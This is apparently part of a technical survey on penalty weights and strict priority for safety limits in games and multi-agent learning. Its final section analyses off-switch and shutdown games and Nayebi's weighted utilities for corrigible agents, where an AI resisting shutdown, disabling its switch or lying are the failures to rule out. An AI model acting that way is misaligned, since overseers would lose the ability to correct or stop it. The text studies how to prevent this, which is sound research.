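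A penalised game has payoffs MA + B, which is M times A + B/M, so Mills's theorem applies with ε = 1/M. For large M,

value of the penalised game ≈ M · V_A + V_R,

where V_A is the value of the failure game and V_R is the value of the restricted game, in which the players compete over ordinary loss using only strategies that are optimal for failure. The error goes to zero as M grows.

In the bank's game, V_A is 0 because the bank can always prevent a failure by closing. Closing is the bank's only optimal strategy in the failure game, while every attack probability is optimal for the attacker because the attacker can't guarantee a positive chance of failure. In the restricted game, the bank therefore stays closed and the attacker maximises 1 − a by choosing a = 0. So V_R is 1, and the exact value, M/(M + 1), approaches 1 as M grows. In the game with two gates, each player's only optimal strategy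 in the failure game is to choose each gate half the time, so V_A and V_R are both 1/2. The formula is exact in this game, since the penalised value is M/2 + 1/2.

The restricted game also tells us about the limiting strategies. Let x_M be an optimal strategy for the attacker in the penalised game, and let y be any strategy of the defender that is optimal in the failure game. The attacker's strategy guarantees the penalised value, so

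M · A(x_M, y) + B(x_M, y) ≥ M · V_A + V_R − (an error that goes to zero).

Since y is optimal in the failure game, A(x_M, y) is at most V_A, so B(x_M, y) is at least V_R minus the error. In the limit, the attacker's strategy guarantees V_R against every y that is optimal in the failure game, so it is optimal in the restricted game. The same argument works for the defender. Therefore, every limit of penalised equilibria in a finite zero-sum game is an equilibrium of the restricted game.

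The restricted game requires a strategy to minimize failure against every opponent strategy, whereas lexicographic equilibrium requires this only against the strategy the opponent actually uses. If the attacker never attacks, opening is as safe as closing, so the lexicographic bank opens. The restricted game rules out opening because it would be dangerous if the attacker did attack.

A game in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) is a harder test because both players have several optimal strategies for the first priority. The table shows what the row player receives from the column player. Terms multiplied by t = 1/M are second-priority payoffs, and the rest are first-priority payoffs.

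| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | t | −1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | −t | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When t = 0, each player's optimal strategies are the mixtures of the first two options that give the first a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. In the restricted game, the row player receives their own probability of playing the first option minus the column player's, so both players raise that probability to 2/3. For every positive t, each player's only optimal strategy gives the four options probabilities in the proportions 2 : 1 : t : 0. As t goes to zero, this strategy approaches (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0), which is the equilibrium strategy of the restricted game.

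This limit isn't a lexicographic equilibrium. A player who always chooses the first option against an opponent playing the limit keeps the same first-priority payoff, 0, and raises the second-priority payoff from 0 to 1/3. At any positive t, the opponent's small chance of playing the third option cancels this gain.

In finite zero-sum games, penalised equilibria can also be chosen so that they converge as M grows. By a theorem of Lloyd Shapley and Roger Snow, the value for all large enough M is a single ratio of polynomials in M, such as M/(M + 1). Each player also has an optimal strategy whose probabilities are ratios of this kind, so the strategy converges. *Value-Positivity for Matrix Games* (Chatterjee, Oliu-Barton and Saona, 2024) builds on this theorem and gives an algorithm that finds these formulas in polynomial time. Mills showed that V_R alone can be found by solving one linear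 programme about twice the size of the original.

Dinah Rosenberg and Sylvain Sorin extended Mills's theorem from tables of payoffs to zero-sum games with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded sets of strategies. According to Attia and colleagues, the extension covers discounted stochastic games, in which the players' actions affect both the payoffs and the next state, as long as only the payoffs change. A linear penalty meets this condition because it doesn't change the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

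### Infinite weights

If no finite M is fully satisfactory, one could try an infinite one. A single utility can represent strict priorities if it may take infinite values, by Herzberg's theorem (see the section on the three kinds of requirement). The same approach seems to solve the problem in the bank's game.

An ordered field is a number system with the usual rules for addition, multiplication, division and order, such as the real numbers. Some larger ordered fields also contain infinite numbers and infinitesimals, which are smaller in size than every positive real number. *Ordered Field Property for Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Avrachenkov, Ejov and colleagues, 2017) credits Hermann Weyl with a proof that if all the payoffs in a finite two-player zero-sum game belong to an ordered field, so does its value. Shapley and Snow's formulas calculate the value and a pair of optimal strategies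 from the payoffs by ordinary arithmetic, so the probabilities in those strategies belong to the field too.

The bank's game therefore has an equilibrium when M is infinite. The formula is still a = p = 1/(M + 1), but this probability is now a positive infinitesimal. The probability of failure is its square, which is infinitely smaller, and the value is infinitely close to 1.

This doesn't contradict Fishburn's proof, because the game now allows infinitesimal probabilities. An infinite M gives safety strict priority as long as the probabilities are real numbers. But when an attack has probability 1/(M + 1), opening adds M/(M + 1) to the bank's expected penalty, which is almost exactly the value of a day's business, and the bank is again indifferent. The players no longer give safety strict priority, because they can trade an infinitesimal risk against money.

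It is also unclear which infinitesimals to allow. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, argues that the hyperreals contain far too many. Their standard construction assigns a size of 0 or 1 to every set of whole numbers, with size 0 for all finite sets. If we sort the whole numbers into a million classes by their remainder after division by a million, exactly one class has size 1, and nothing about the classes explains which one. Hammond prefers to start from the smallest field that contains the real numbers and one infinitesimal ε. Its members are ratios of polynomials in ε. This is enough for the bank, since with ε = 1/M the equilibrium probability is ε/(1 + ε). Equilibria of games with three or more players can involve square roots, which need a larger field.

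Hammond uses infinitesimal probabilities to describe what players would believe after a move they were sure nobody would make. They are less helpful as instructions to the bank, because no randomising device can open a payment system with infinitesimal probability. Rounding these probabilities to the nearest real number gives a = p = 0, and the bank again has a reason to deviate.

### A weaker equilibrium for security games

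The same problem has come up in research on computer and infrastructure security. In *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders*, Rass, König and colleagues (2022) model a defender who compares whole distributions of losses, starting with the probability of the worst loss. Some of them had earlier claimed that such games always have equilibria, and the 2022 paper corrects that claim after Bürgin and colleagues found counterexamples.

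In one counterexample, the attacker and the defender each have two strategies, and the loss is 1, 2 or 3. The table shows the probabilities of the two larger losses.

| | Defender's first strategy | Defender's second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's first strategy | loss of 3: 0.5; loss of 2: 0.2 | loss of 3: 0.1; loss of 2: 0.3 |
| Attacker's second strategy | loss of 3: 0.1; loss of 2: 0.1 | loss of 3: 0.5; loss of 2: 0.2 |

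If only the worst loss matters, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix equally, and a loss of 3 then has probability 0.3. But the attacker can switch to always playing the first strategy, which keeps the probability of a loss of 3 at 0.3 and raises the probability of a loss of 2 from 0.2 to 0.25. The equal mixture is therefore not a lexicographic equilibrium. Since any lexicographic equilibrium must also be an equilibrium for the worst loss, the game has none.

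Rass and colleagues respond by weakening the definition of equilibrium to let a player have a profitable deviation on a lower priority, as long as the opponent could then make the player worse off on a higher one. The equal mixture qualifies because, if the attacker always uses the first strategy, the defender can switch to the second, which lowers the probability of a loss of 3 to 0.1.

With two priorities, every limit of penalised equilibria in a finite zero-sum game meets this weaker definition. The limit is an equilibrium for the first priority, so no deviation improves the first priority. It is also an equilibrium of the restricted game, so any deviation that improves the second priority must use a strategy that isn't optimal for the first. By definition, the opponent has a reply to such a strategy that takes the player below the value of the first-priority game. For example, if the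 bank opens every day, the attacker is certain to cause a failure by attacking.

Rass and colleagues compute their equilibria with a series of linear programmes. The first finds the best guarantee on the top priority. Each later programme improves the next priority while keeping the guarantees already found, and the process ends when only one strategy is left or no priorities remain.

The weaker definition is more persuasive when the opponent can react. Rass and colleagues have repeated games in mind, where a bank that started opening every day would soon be attacked. In a game played only once, the attacker cannot react, so a bank that is sure the attacker will stay away should open.

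### A small positive limit

A designer can also replace strict priority with a limit c slightly above zero and use the hinge penalty. Suppose the bank must keep its probability of failure at or below 0.01, and the attacker makes ordinary trade-offs and values one failure as much as nine days of the bank's lost business. The only constrained equilibrium is then a = p = 0.1. The attacker is indifferent because attacking gains 9 × 0.1 and staying away gains 1 − 0.1. The bank would like to open more often, but its probability of failure is already at the limit, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

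The required weight is now bounded, since any M of at least 99 works whatever the attacker does. If the attack probability a is 0.01 or less, the bank can open every day without exceeding the limit, so no penalty is needed. If a is higher, the bank stays within the limit when M is greater than (1 − a)/a, which is less than 99. The exactness theorem for constrained equilibria gives almost the same number, 1/0.01 = 100, because the bank can always close, which leaves a slack of 0.01.

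But the limit can't be too small. With a limit of 0.0001, the bound rises to 9999 and the equilibrium attack probability falls to 0.001, while the bank still opens 10% of the time. As the limit goes to zero, the constrained equilibrium approaches a = 0 and p = 0.1, where the bank would again do better by opening every day.

Another remedy is to keep the probability of attack above a fixed minimum. This resembles Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand", which Hammond reviews, where players choose every strategy with at least a small probability. Suppose stray attacks from elsewhere keep a at 0.001 or more, whatever the attacker intends. The required weight (1 − a)/a is then at most 999. At any higher M, the bank always stays closed and the attacker keeps a at 0.001. This is also a lexicographic equilibrium, because the bank now always faces a risk that it can avoid by staying closed.

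This remedy doesn't work for the two gates. The intruder already attacks both often. The problem arises because the gates tie on failure when the guard mixes equally, and a minimum probability for each gate doesn't break that tie.

### Taking turns

The players in all these examples choose at the same time, which gives them a reason to be unpredictable. If they move in turn and see each other's moves, the difficulty often disappears. Suppose the bank decides first and the attacker can see whether the system is open. Opening leads to an attack and certain failure, while closing only loses a day's business, so the bank closes and the attacker stays away. If the attacker moves first and the bank can see whether there is an attack, the bank closes when there is one and opens otherwise. Both versions have lexicographic equilibria in pure strategies, and a linear penalty with any M above 1 preserves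 them.

*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) proves a much more general result for zero-sum games with finitely many states, in which one player moves at each state and chance may influence what happens next. A player has a ranked list of goals, each of which is to reach or avoid certain states. A self-driving car, for example, might put avoiding crashes first and performance second.

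These games always have a lexicographic value, so it makes no difference which player commits to a strategy first. Both players have optimal deterministic strategies that require memory only of which goals the player has already achieved or missed.

Chatterjee and colleagues compute the strategies one goal at a time. They solve the game for the first goal, delete every action that isn't optimal for it, solve what remains for the second goal, and so on. But a strategy can use only the remaining actions and still not be optimal for the first goal. If the first goal is to reach a target and the second is to avoid a hazard, a player might circle among safe states forever, keeping the target within reach but never getting there. The algorithm therefore also requires the player, in the later stages, to reach the target with the highest achievable probability.

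For a fixed number of goals, deciding whether a player can guarantee a given result is in NP ∩ coNP, which is also the best known classification for a single goal. The problem becomes harder when the number of goals can grow.

A finite penalty weight should be enough in these games when the states that the players want to reach or avoid end the game. Each player then needs to consider only the finitely many strategies that pick one fixed action in each state. The probabilities of failure under these strategies take finitely many values, so there is a positive loss gap, and the argument for pure equilibria applies.

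Mean payoff games show the same pattern. Two players take turns moving along the edges of a graph, each move has a payment, and the players care about the average payment per move. *Tropical linear-fractional programming and parametric mean payoff games* (2011) considers payments that include a term multiplied by ε. For all small enough ε, the value is exactly χ + εκ, where χ and κ are constants, and the same strategies stay optimal. With ε = 1/M, the penalised value is Mχ + κ for all large enough M. By contrast, the bank's value of M/(M + 1) is below its limit at every finite weight.

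## Computing the equilibria and adjusting the weight

The formulas for a sufficient weight depend on multipliers, slack or loss gaps, and designers rarely know these in advance. They can find the weight by trial instead:

1. Choose a moderate weight M and compute an equilibrium of the penalised game.
2. Measure how far each player's failure loss exceeds the limit.
3. Stop if every excess is below a chosen tolerance and no player could gain more than a chosen amount ε by changing strategy alone.
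4. Otherwise raise the weight and solve again, starting from the last equilibrium.

For the two operators with a hinge penalty, suppose the weight starts at 1 and rises tenfold each time. At weights of 1 and 10, both operators cut as many corners as they can, and each exceeds the limit by 0.07. At 100, both choose 5/12 and the excess is zero, so the procedure stops. The designer doesn't need to know the threshold, which is 30, because a penalised equilibrium that meets every limit is always a constrained equilibrium.

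The measurements can also reveal a problem that a larger weight won't fix. If every player has a permitted reply, no excess at an equilibrium can be larger than Δu/M. In the precaution game, where two companies each maintain half of a flood barrier, Δu is 1, so this bound is 0.01 at M = 100. At an equilibrium where neither company maintains its half, the excess over a limit of zero is 1, which is above the bound. So at least one company has no permitted reply, and the designer should change the measure of failure or the available strategies.

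Starting from the last equilibrium saves time, but it can keep the solver following a bad one. In the precaution game, for example, a solver that finds the mixed equilibrium may follow it as M rises, even though a flood becomes more likely. Repeating the search from several starting points, including the safest known profile, is therefore worthwhile.

### Raising the weight automatically

The 2009 penalty method of Facchinei and Kanzow adjusts the weights while the solver is still running. Whenever player i is over the limit, the method compares how steeply the player's utility and penalty change with the player's own strategy. It raises that player's weight M_i if

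steepness of utility > a · M_i · steepness of the excess,

where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It then runs one or more steps of any suitable solver and checks again. An earlier rule by Masao Fukushima required an exact solution of the penalised game before each change of weight.

The test works because utility and penalty are equally steep at an unsafe penalised equilibrium, unless the player is at the edge of the available range. Since a is less than 1, the inequality holds near any such profile, and the weight rises before the solver can converge there. For an operator over the limit, the steepness of utility is 3 and that of the excess is 0.1. With a = 0.5, the weight keeps rising until it reaches 60 or the operator is back within the limit.

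If the weights eventually stop rising, every profile that the method approaches is a constrained equilibrium. If player i's weight rises forever and the strategies stay bounded, the steepness of the excess must go to zero as the method runs, because the steepness of utility is bounded. Facchinei and Kanzow conclude that the method then approaches a profile of one of three kinds. In the first, player i is over the limit and can't reduce the excess alone, as in the precaution game. In the second, player i is within the limit, but the constraints are degenerate at that point and player i's reply isn't the best permitted one. In the third, player i's reply is the best permitted one.

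Because an exact penalty has kinks, their program replaces it with a smooth approximation,

M_i · (sum of the cubed excesses + ε)^(1/3),

where ε is now a small smoothing parameter, and makes ε ten times smaller whenever the solver succeeds. In 44 runs on problems with up to 48 players and 576 variables, it failed three times, always because the strategies ran off towards infinity. The largest weight at the end of a successful run was anywhere from 1 to 100,000. Size was a poor guide to difficulty: a problem with 222 variables took 14,637 solver steps, while one with 576 took 1,392. Facchinei and Kanzow suggest keeping simple private limits, such as the range of each variable, as constraints and penalising only the limits that link the players. If those ranges are bounded, the strategies can't run off to infinity.

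The one run reported in detail had two players and three variables. The combined excess was 31.6 at a weight of 1, 0.065 at 10 and 0.019 at 100. Six more rounds at a weight of 100 reduced it to 0.0002, falling each time by a factor of about 2.15, the cube root of 10. This rate is expected from the smoothing, because the smooth penalty is flat at the limit and so leaves an excess proportional to the cube root of ε. The slow finish therefore doesn't mean that the weight was too small.

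When a problem had infinitely many equilibria, the method seemed to reach the same one from every starting point. Smoothing may explain this too, since a smooth penalty with equal weights selects the variational equilibrium of a game with a shared limit. But in one problem, the method reached a different equilibrium when the solver was allowed more steps per round. The extra steps can affect when each player's weight rises, and unequal weights select different equilibria.

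### Why large weights are slow

In the earlier example, two players want x_1 to be close to 1 and x_2 close to 1/2, while the sum must not exceed 1. Both now receive a penalty of M/2 times the square of the excess, and each repeatedly changes their number by h times the slope of their own score. If h is larger than 1/(M + 1), the sum overshoots the limit by more and more. But the penalty depends only on the sum, so it doesn't help the players settle how to divide it. Each step removes a fraction 2h of the error in the division, whatever M is.

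At M = 9, h can be almost 0.1, and the error in the division halves in about three steps. At M = 999, h must be below 0.001, and the error takes about 350 steps to halve. A hinge penalty has a similar problem at its kink. With M = 1000 and h = 0.001, a single correction moves each number by about 1, the whole range from 0 to 1.

Kanzow and Steck make the difficulty of solving games with kinks their main reason for using an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a squared penalty with an estimate λ_i of the player's multiplier. Player i maximises

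u_i − (M/2) · max(0, L_i − c + λ_i/M)².

After each round, the method replaces λ_i with

max(0, λ_i + M · (L_i − c)).

The augmented Lagrangian has a slope of λ_i at the limit, where a plain squared penalty is flat. If λ_i is right, the player can stop exactly at the limit, even though M is finite and the penalty is smooth.

In the example with the shared limit, both multipliers are 1/2 at the variational equilibrium, (0.75, 0.25). The table shows three rounds at a constant weight of 9, starting from an estimate of zero for both players.

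| Round | Multiplier estimate | Players' choices | Excess | Weight for the same excess with a plain squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0.775, 0.275) | 0.05 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.45 | (0.7525, 0.2525) | 0.005 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.495 | (0.75025, 0.25025) | 0.0005 | 999 |

Each round divides the error in the multiplier by M + 1, so a larger weight still means fewer rounds. Kanzow and Steck raise the weight only when progress is too slow. After each round, they measure the remaining excess, together with any positive multiplier on a limit that isn't binding. For problems with up to 100 variables, they multiply the weight by 10 unless this measure has fallen to a tenth of its previous value. For larger problems, they double the weight unless the measure has halved. In the example, a starting weight of 1 only halves the excess in each round, so the method raises the weight to 10. Each later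 round divides the excess by 11, so the weight stays at 10.

They ran the method with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, whereas Facchinei and Kanzow usually reached an accuracy of about 10⁻⁴. They also limit the estimates carried into the next round to a million, because their convergence proofs require those estimates to stay bounded. M has no cap and can rise forever if the players can't reach safety. The method looks for profiles that satisfy each player's first-order conditions. In games that aren't concave, such a profile may not be an equilibrium, so the designer should still check whether any player has a better reply.

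Zhong and colleagues used an augmented Lagrangian in their traffic games to avoid the collisions and overcautious driving that came with hand-set weights. Because their limits apply to collision probabilities, the solver must also calculate those probabilities. Suppose the actual gap between two cars is normally distributed around the planned gap, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The gap then has at most a 1% chance of falling to zero if the planned gap is at least 2.33 × 0.5, or about 1.16 metres, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit with a safety margin.

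A logarithmic barrier approaches the limit from the safe side. Player i maximises u_i + μ · log(c − L_i), which falls without bound as the loss L_i approaches c. For the two operators, the solution leaves a margin of μ/30 below the limit, which vanishes as μ goes to zero. With μ = 0.03, the margin is 0.001. In a game, simultaneous moves can carry the players over the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. If both operators are at 0.4, either could move to 0.42 alone and just meet the limit, but if both move, each risk rises to 0.0504, which is over the limit. A solver has to shorten such joint steps, and it needs a starting profile strictly within every limit.

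### Capping the multipliers

An algorithm for very large games also uses both penalties and multipliers. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (Davis, Waugh and Bowling, 2019) studies two-player zero-sum games with many moves and hidden information, such as poker, in which one player's strategy must satisfy a set of limits. The algorithm builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, which improves both players' strategies over many rounds of simulated play. For each decision, this method keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to these totals, ignoring negative ones, and the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

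Davis and colleagues add to this a learned multiplier for each limit and keep each multiplier between 0 and a cap β. They prove that, as for a single agent, this cap in effect gives the player a hinge penalty of β times the sum of the excesses. If the cap applies to the sum of the multipliers instead, the penalty is β times the largest excess.

This choice matters when the limits conflict. Suppose a player chooses x between 0 and 1 and has a utility of x, but one limit requires x ≤ 0.3 and another requires x ≥ 0.5. Uncapped multipliers would grow forever because no x meets both limits. The sum of the excesses is smallest, at 0.2, for every x from 0.3 to 0.5, so with separate caps above 1 the player chooses 0.5 and breaks only the first limit. With a cap above 1 on the sum of the multipliers, the player chooses 0.4 and breaks each limit by 0.1. In general, with separate caps, the method approaches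 a total violation within Δu/β of the smallest possible.

In a small poker game, Davis and colleagues used observed hands to estimate how an opponent plays, then turned the estimates into limits on a model of the opponent's strategy. These limits usually conflicted slightly because they came from separate estimates, but the method still produced useful counter-strategies. With loose limits, based on 99% confidence intervals, fewer than 100 observed games were enough on average for the counter-strategies to do better than an equilibrium strategy.

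If the limits can be met, the average strategy comes fully within them whenever β is larger than every multiplier. The designer can test whether β is large enough by running the algorithm for a while. If the average multiplier is close to β, then β is too low, and the designer doubles it and runs the algorithm again.

When the cap β is large, the bound on the distance from equilibrium after T rounds is roughly proportional to β/√T, so doubling β requires four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. A cap only just above the largest multiplier also requires many rounds, because the bound on the excess is inversely proportional to the difference between the cap and that multiplier.

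Davis and colleagues' main test was a game in which a patroller tries to catch an evader crossing a grid and should be back at base by the end. Earlier researchers had used a large penalty for failing to return, but Davis and colleagues limited the probability of failure instead. After 100,000 rounds on a 16 × 8 grid, that probability was within 0.001 of each limit they tried, and the strategies were nearly as good as those from an exact linear programme. On a 20 × 10 grid, the linear programme took more than ten times as long. In this game the multipliers converged even without a cap.

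### How errors grow with the weight

A solver that stops early returns an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. This raises the bound on the excess from Δu/M to (Δu + ε)/M. Permitted replies incur no penalty, so none can improve a player's utility by more than ε.

A sharper bound holds when the penalty is exact. Suppose a player who exceeds the limit by e can get back within it by losing at most M_0 · e in utility. At a weight M above M_0, getting back within the limit gains the player at least (M − M_0) · e. This gain can't be more than ε, so the excess is at most ε/(M − M_0). For the two operators, M_0 is 30. With M = 60 and ε = 0.03, the sharper bound is 0.001, whereas the first bound is about 0.05.

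Errors in the failure loss are harder to control, because the penalty multiplies them. If the estimated loss is wrong by up to η, the payoff is wrong by up to Mη. Comparing two strategies involves two such errors, so an exact equilibrium of the estimated game may be accurate only to ε = 2Mη in the true game. For the operators, the true excess is then at most 2Mη/(M − 30).

Suppose the regulator estimates each failure probability from simulated runs. When the true probability is about 0.05, the standard error after n runs is about √(0.0475/n). The penalty multiplies this error by M, so keeping the resulting standard error in the payoff to 0.1 takes about 4.75M² runs.

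| Weight M | Largest possible excess | Simulated runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4η | 17,100 |
| 300 | 2.2η | 427,500 |
| 3000 | 2.02η | 42,750,000 |

The excess bound never falls below 2η, so raising the weight beyond a few times the threshold adds little safety. The number of runs, however, grows with the square of the weight.

The linear penalty is more sensitive to estimation errors because it also acts on errors below the limit. Suppose two maintenance plans are worth 6 and 2, and both fail with probability 0.001. If the estimates are 0.0011 for the better plan and 0.0010 for the other, the error lowers the better plan's penalized payoff by 0.1 at M = 1000, which is too little to change the choice. At M = 100,000 it lowers the payoff by 10, and the player picks the worse plan with no gain in safety.

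### Several learners

When several agents learn together with a common reward, the results depend on whether they can coordinate their random choices. Suppose two robots can each lift one end of a crate. The team earns 1 if both lift and nothing otherwise. If at least one robot lifts, the probability of an accident is 0.1, and the limit on that probability is 0.05.

If both robots can see the same coin toss, they lift together half the time and earn 0.5 on average. The team can then choose any mixture of joint actions, so its problem is a linear programme and strong duality holds, as it does for a single agent. In a task with many steps, one shared random draw at the start is enough, because the team can use it to choose a complete joint policy.

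If the robots must randomise independently, they do best by each lifting with probability 0.293. At least one then lifts half the time, which uses up the limit, but both lift only 8.6% of the time, so the team earns 0.086. No multiplier leads to this solution. For a given multiplier λ, the score

reward − λ · (L − 0.05)

is linear in each robot's probability, so some deterministic choice always gives the highest score. Below λ = 10 the best choice is for both always to lift, and above it neither ever lifts. At λ = 10 both choices score 0.5, far more than the 0.086 that the team can actually earn within the limit. Strong duality fails, and a learned multiplier may swing back and forth around 10.

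A hinge penalty on the team's total risk still works, but it needs a larger weight. Always lifting would raise the reward from 0.086 to 1 and exceed the limit by 0.05, so the weight M must be above 0.914/0.05, or about 18.3. With a shared coin, any weight above 10 is enough. Even at a sufficient weight, robots that learn separately may not find the best solution. If one never lifts, the other gains nothing by lifting, so never lifting is an equilibrium at every weight.

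Agents that share both a reward and a limit can avoid some instability by changing their strategies one at a time. If there are finitely many pure strategies, and each change stays within the limit and raises the common reward, the process must end at a point where no agent has a better permitted pure strategy. The same argument covers potential games, in which players have different utilities but, when one player changes strategy, a single function changes by exactly as much as that player's utility. It doesn't cover games where each player has a separate limit, because one player's permitted move can push another over their limit.

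Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, extend this idea to tasks with many steps, in which the agents must be safe in every state they visit. Each agent has a task policy for earning reward and a separate safety policy that doesn't take reward into account. The agents first improve their safety policies in turn, which gives a set of states from which those policies can keep the team safe forever. Inside the set, the agents then improve their task policies in turn, using only actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. Outside the set, they follow the safety policies. Taking turns also saves computation. With five agents and ten actions each, an update compares 50 actions per state instead of 100,000 combinations.

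This process provably converges to a constrained equilibrium if there are finitely many states and actions and each joint action has a predictable result. It extends to random results if safety must hold with certainty, but the safety policies then have to allow for every possible next state. As with the viability kernel, no state qualifies as safe if every action carries some risk.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the safety policies. No agent can enlarge the safe set alone, but several agents might do so together. The set the algorithm finds can depend on the initial policies and the order of the turns. For example, if two companies in a repeated precaution game start with policies that neglect both halves of the barrier, neither can improve safety by changing its own policy, so the algorithm finds no safe states.

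For larger problems, Li and Azizan replace the tables of values with neural networks. They also replace the explicit check on each action with a learned multiplier for each agent, so the convergence proof no longer applies. In simulations where several agents jointly control a running robot, this version earned much more reward than two earlier safe-learning methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and complied with the limits at least as well. Methods that ignore the safety limits earned still more but violated them heavily.

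## Finite weights or infinite priority in shutdown games

A machine with almost any task has some reason to resist being switched off, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Obeying the off switch must therefore matter more to it than the task. AI safety researchers disagree about how much more, and have proposed both finite weights and strict priority.

### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced in 2017, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot receives the same payoff as the human but may not know what the action is worth. Suppose the action is worth 4 or −2 to the human with equal probability, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the human knows the value and never errs, waiting is worth 2 on average,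 because the action goes ahead only when it is worth 4. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 2 − 3e, so it is better than acting at once or switching off when e is below 1/3.

This incentive comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain the action is worth 1 gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human might err. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the result also assumes a robot that already tries to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Citing work by Carey, *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a robot with wrong beliefs about the human's values or rationality can still resist shutdown.

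Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One approach is to give obedience a value of its own that doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty.

### Five utilities and their weights

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes this approach. ("Corrigible" agents accept correction and shutdown.) In Nayebi's one-round version of the game, an assistant with partial information sends the human a message. It then acts at once, which disables the switch, or waits for approval, or switches itself off. It maximises

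α1U1 + α2U2 + α3U3 + α4U4 + α5U5,

where each U is a separate utility and the weights α decrease from α1 to α5. Nayebi doesn't give numerical weights, so the ones in the table are only an illustration.

| Utility | What it rewards | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching off | −1 or 1 | 64 |
| U2, switch access | minus the change in the estimated chance that the switch works | −1 to 0 | 43 |
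| U3, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 | 42 |
| U4, low impact | minus the average change in a set of other quantities, such as the power supply | −1 to 0 | 41 |
| U5, task | the usefulness of the result | −B to B | 1 |

The weights must also satisfy three conditions:

α1 > α3 + α4/2 + Bα5 (W1)

α3 > α4/2 + Bα5 (W2)

α4 > (2B/|c_min|) · α5 (W3)

Here |c_min| is the smallest non-zero impact the assistant can have. By Theorem 1, under these conditions every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and has no impact. It also has the highest task utility among the policies that do all four.

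W3 is the bound Δu/δ for a finite list of options. Suppose an assistant waits and tells the truth but has some impact. Removing the impact gains at least |c_min| · α4 and loses at most 2Bα5, since task utility can fall by no more than 2B. So the utility range Δu is 2B, the loss gap δ is |c_min|, and the ratio α4/α5 corresponds to the penalty weight M. With B = 1 and a smallest impact of 0.05, the ratio must exceed 2/0.05 = 40, so 41 is enough.

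The other two conditions apply the same reasoning to higher ranks. Replacing a lie with a truth raises U3 by 2 and lowers the weighted total of the ranks below by at most α4 + 2Bα5, which gives W2. The example weights easily meet W2, since 42 exceeds 41/2 + 1 = 21.5, but they only just meet W1, which requires α1 to exceed 63.5. W1 is stricter than necessary. An assistant that waits instead of acting can send the same message as before, so its truthfulness doesn't change and W1 doesn't need the α3 term. Without that term, the condition follows from W2 and the order of the weights.

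### How errors weaken the guarantee

A trained assistant is never exactly optimal. Nayebi's Theorem 2 allows for a control error, the amount by which the policy falls short of the best one, and a model error, the largest difference between the true weighted sum and the learned one. The combined error ε is the control error plus four times the model error. If a policy misbehaves with probability P and correcting it would gain at least Δ each time, a policy within ε of the best must have P ≤ ε/Δ. Adding up the three kinds of misbehaviour gives

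probability of failure ≤ ε · (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3).

The margins Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 show by how much the weights satisfy W1, W2 and W3. For the example weights,

Δ1 = 128 − 84 − 41 − 2 = 1,

Δ2 = 84 − 41 − 2 = 41,

Δ3 = 0.05 · 41 − 2 = 0.05.

The constant in brackets is 1 + 0.02 + 20, or about 21. A combined error of 0.001 therefore allows a failure probability of up to about 2%.

Nearly all of the constant comes from Δ3, so α4 is the weight to raise. Raising α1 alone, however far, lowers the constant only to about 20. If α4 rises to 80, the order of the weights and W1 force the others up too, for instance to 123, 82 and 81. The margins are then 2, 80 and 2, and the constant drops to about 1.

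This calculation holds the error fixed, but the model error is in the weighted sum, so it grows with the weights. If each learned utility can be wrong by up to η, the sum can be wrong by up to η times the total weight, which is 191η for the first set of weights and 367η for the second. The table assumes no control error.

| Weights | Constant | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 43, 42, 41, 1 | 21.0 | 16,100η |
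| 123, 82, 81, 80, 1 | 1.01 | 1490η |
| 6400, 4300, 4200, 4100, 1 | 0.0085 | 650η |

The larger weights still help, but far less than one would expect from the constant. With a smallest impact of 0.05, no weights can bring the bound below 320η, because the total weight is more than 4α4 while Δ3 is less than 0.05α4. Even if every utility is accurate to 0.001, the theorem can't guarantee a failure probability below 32%. A sharper proof would halve these figures, since the model error needs to be counted only twice when the planner maximises the learned utility, but they would depend on the weights in the same way.

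The theorem also requires more accuracy than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes learning each utility to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the error in every possible history. A mean-squared error of 0.0001 allows an error of 1 in one history out of 10,000, and an assistant that searches for high scores may well find that history.

### When the smallest impact is tiny or unavoidable

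Designers can choose B by rescaling the task utility, but the smallest impact depends on the assistant's beliefs. For example, if U4 averages two quantities and a message lowers the estimated chance that the switch works from 0.999 to 0.998, the impact is 0.0005, so the weight α4 must exceed 4000.

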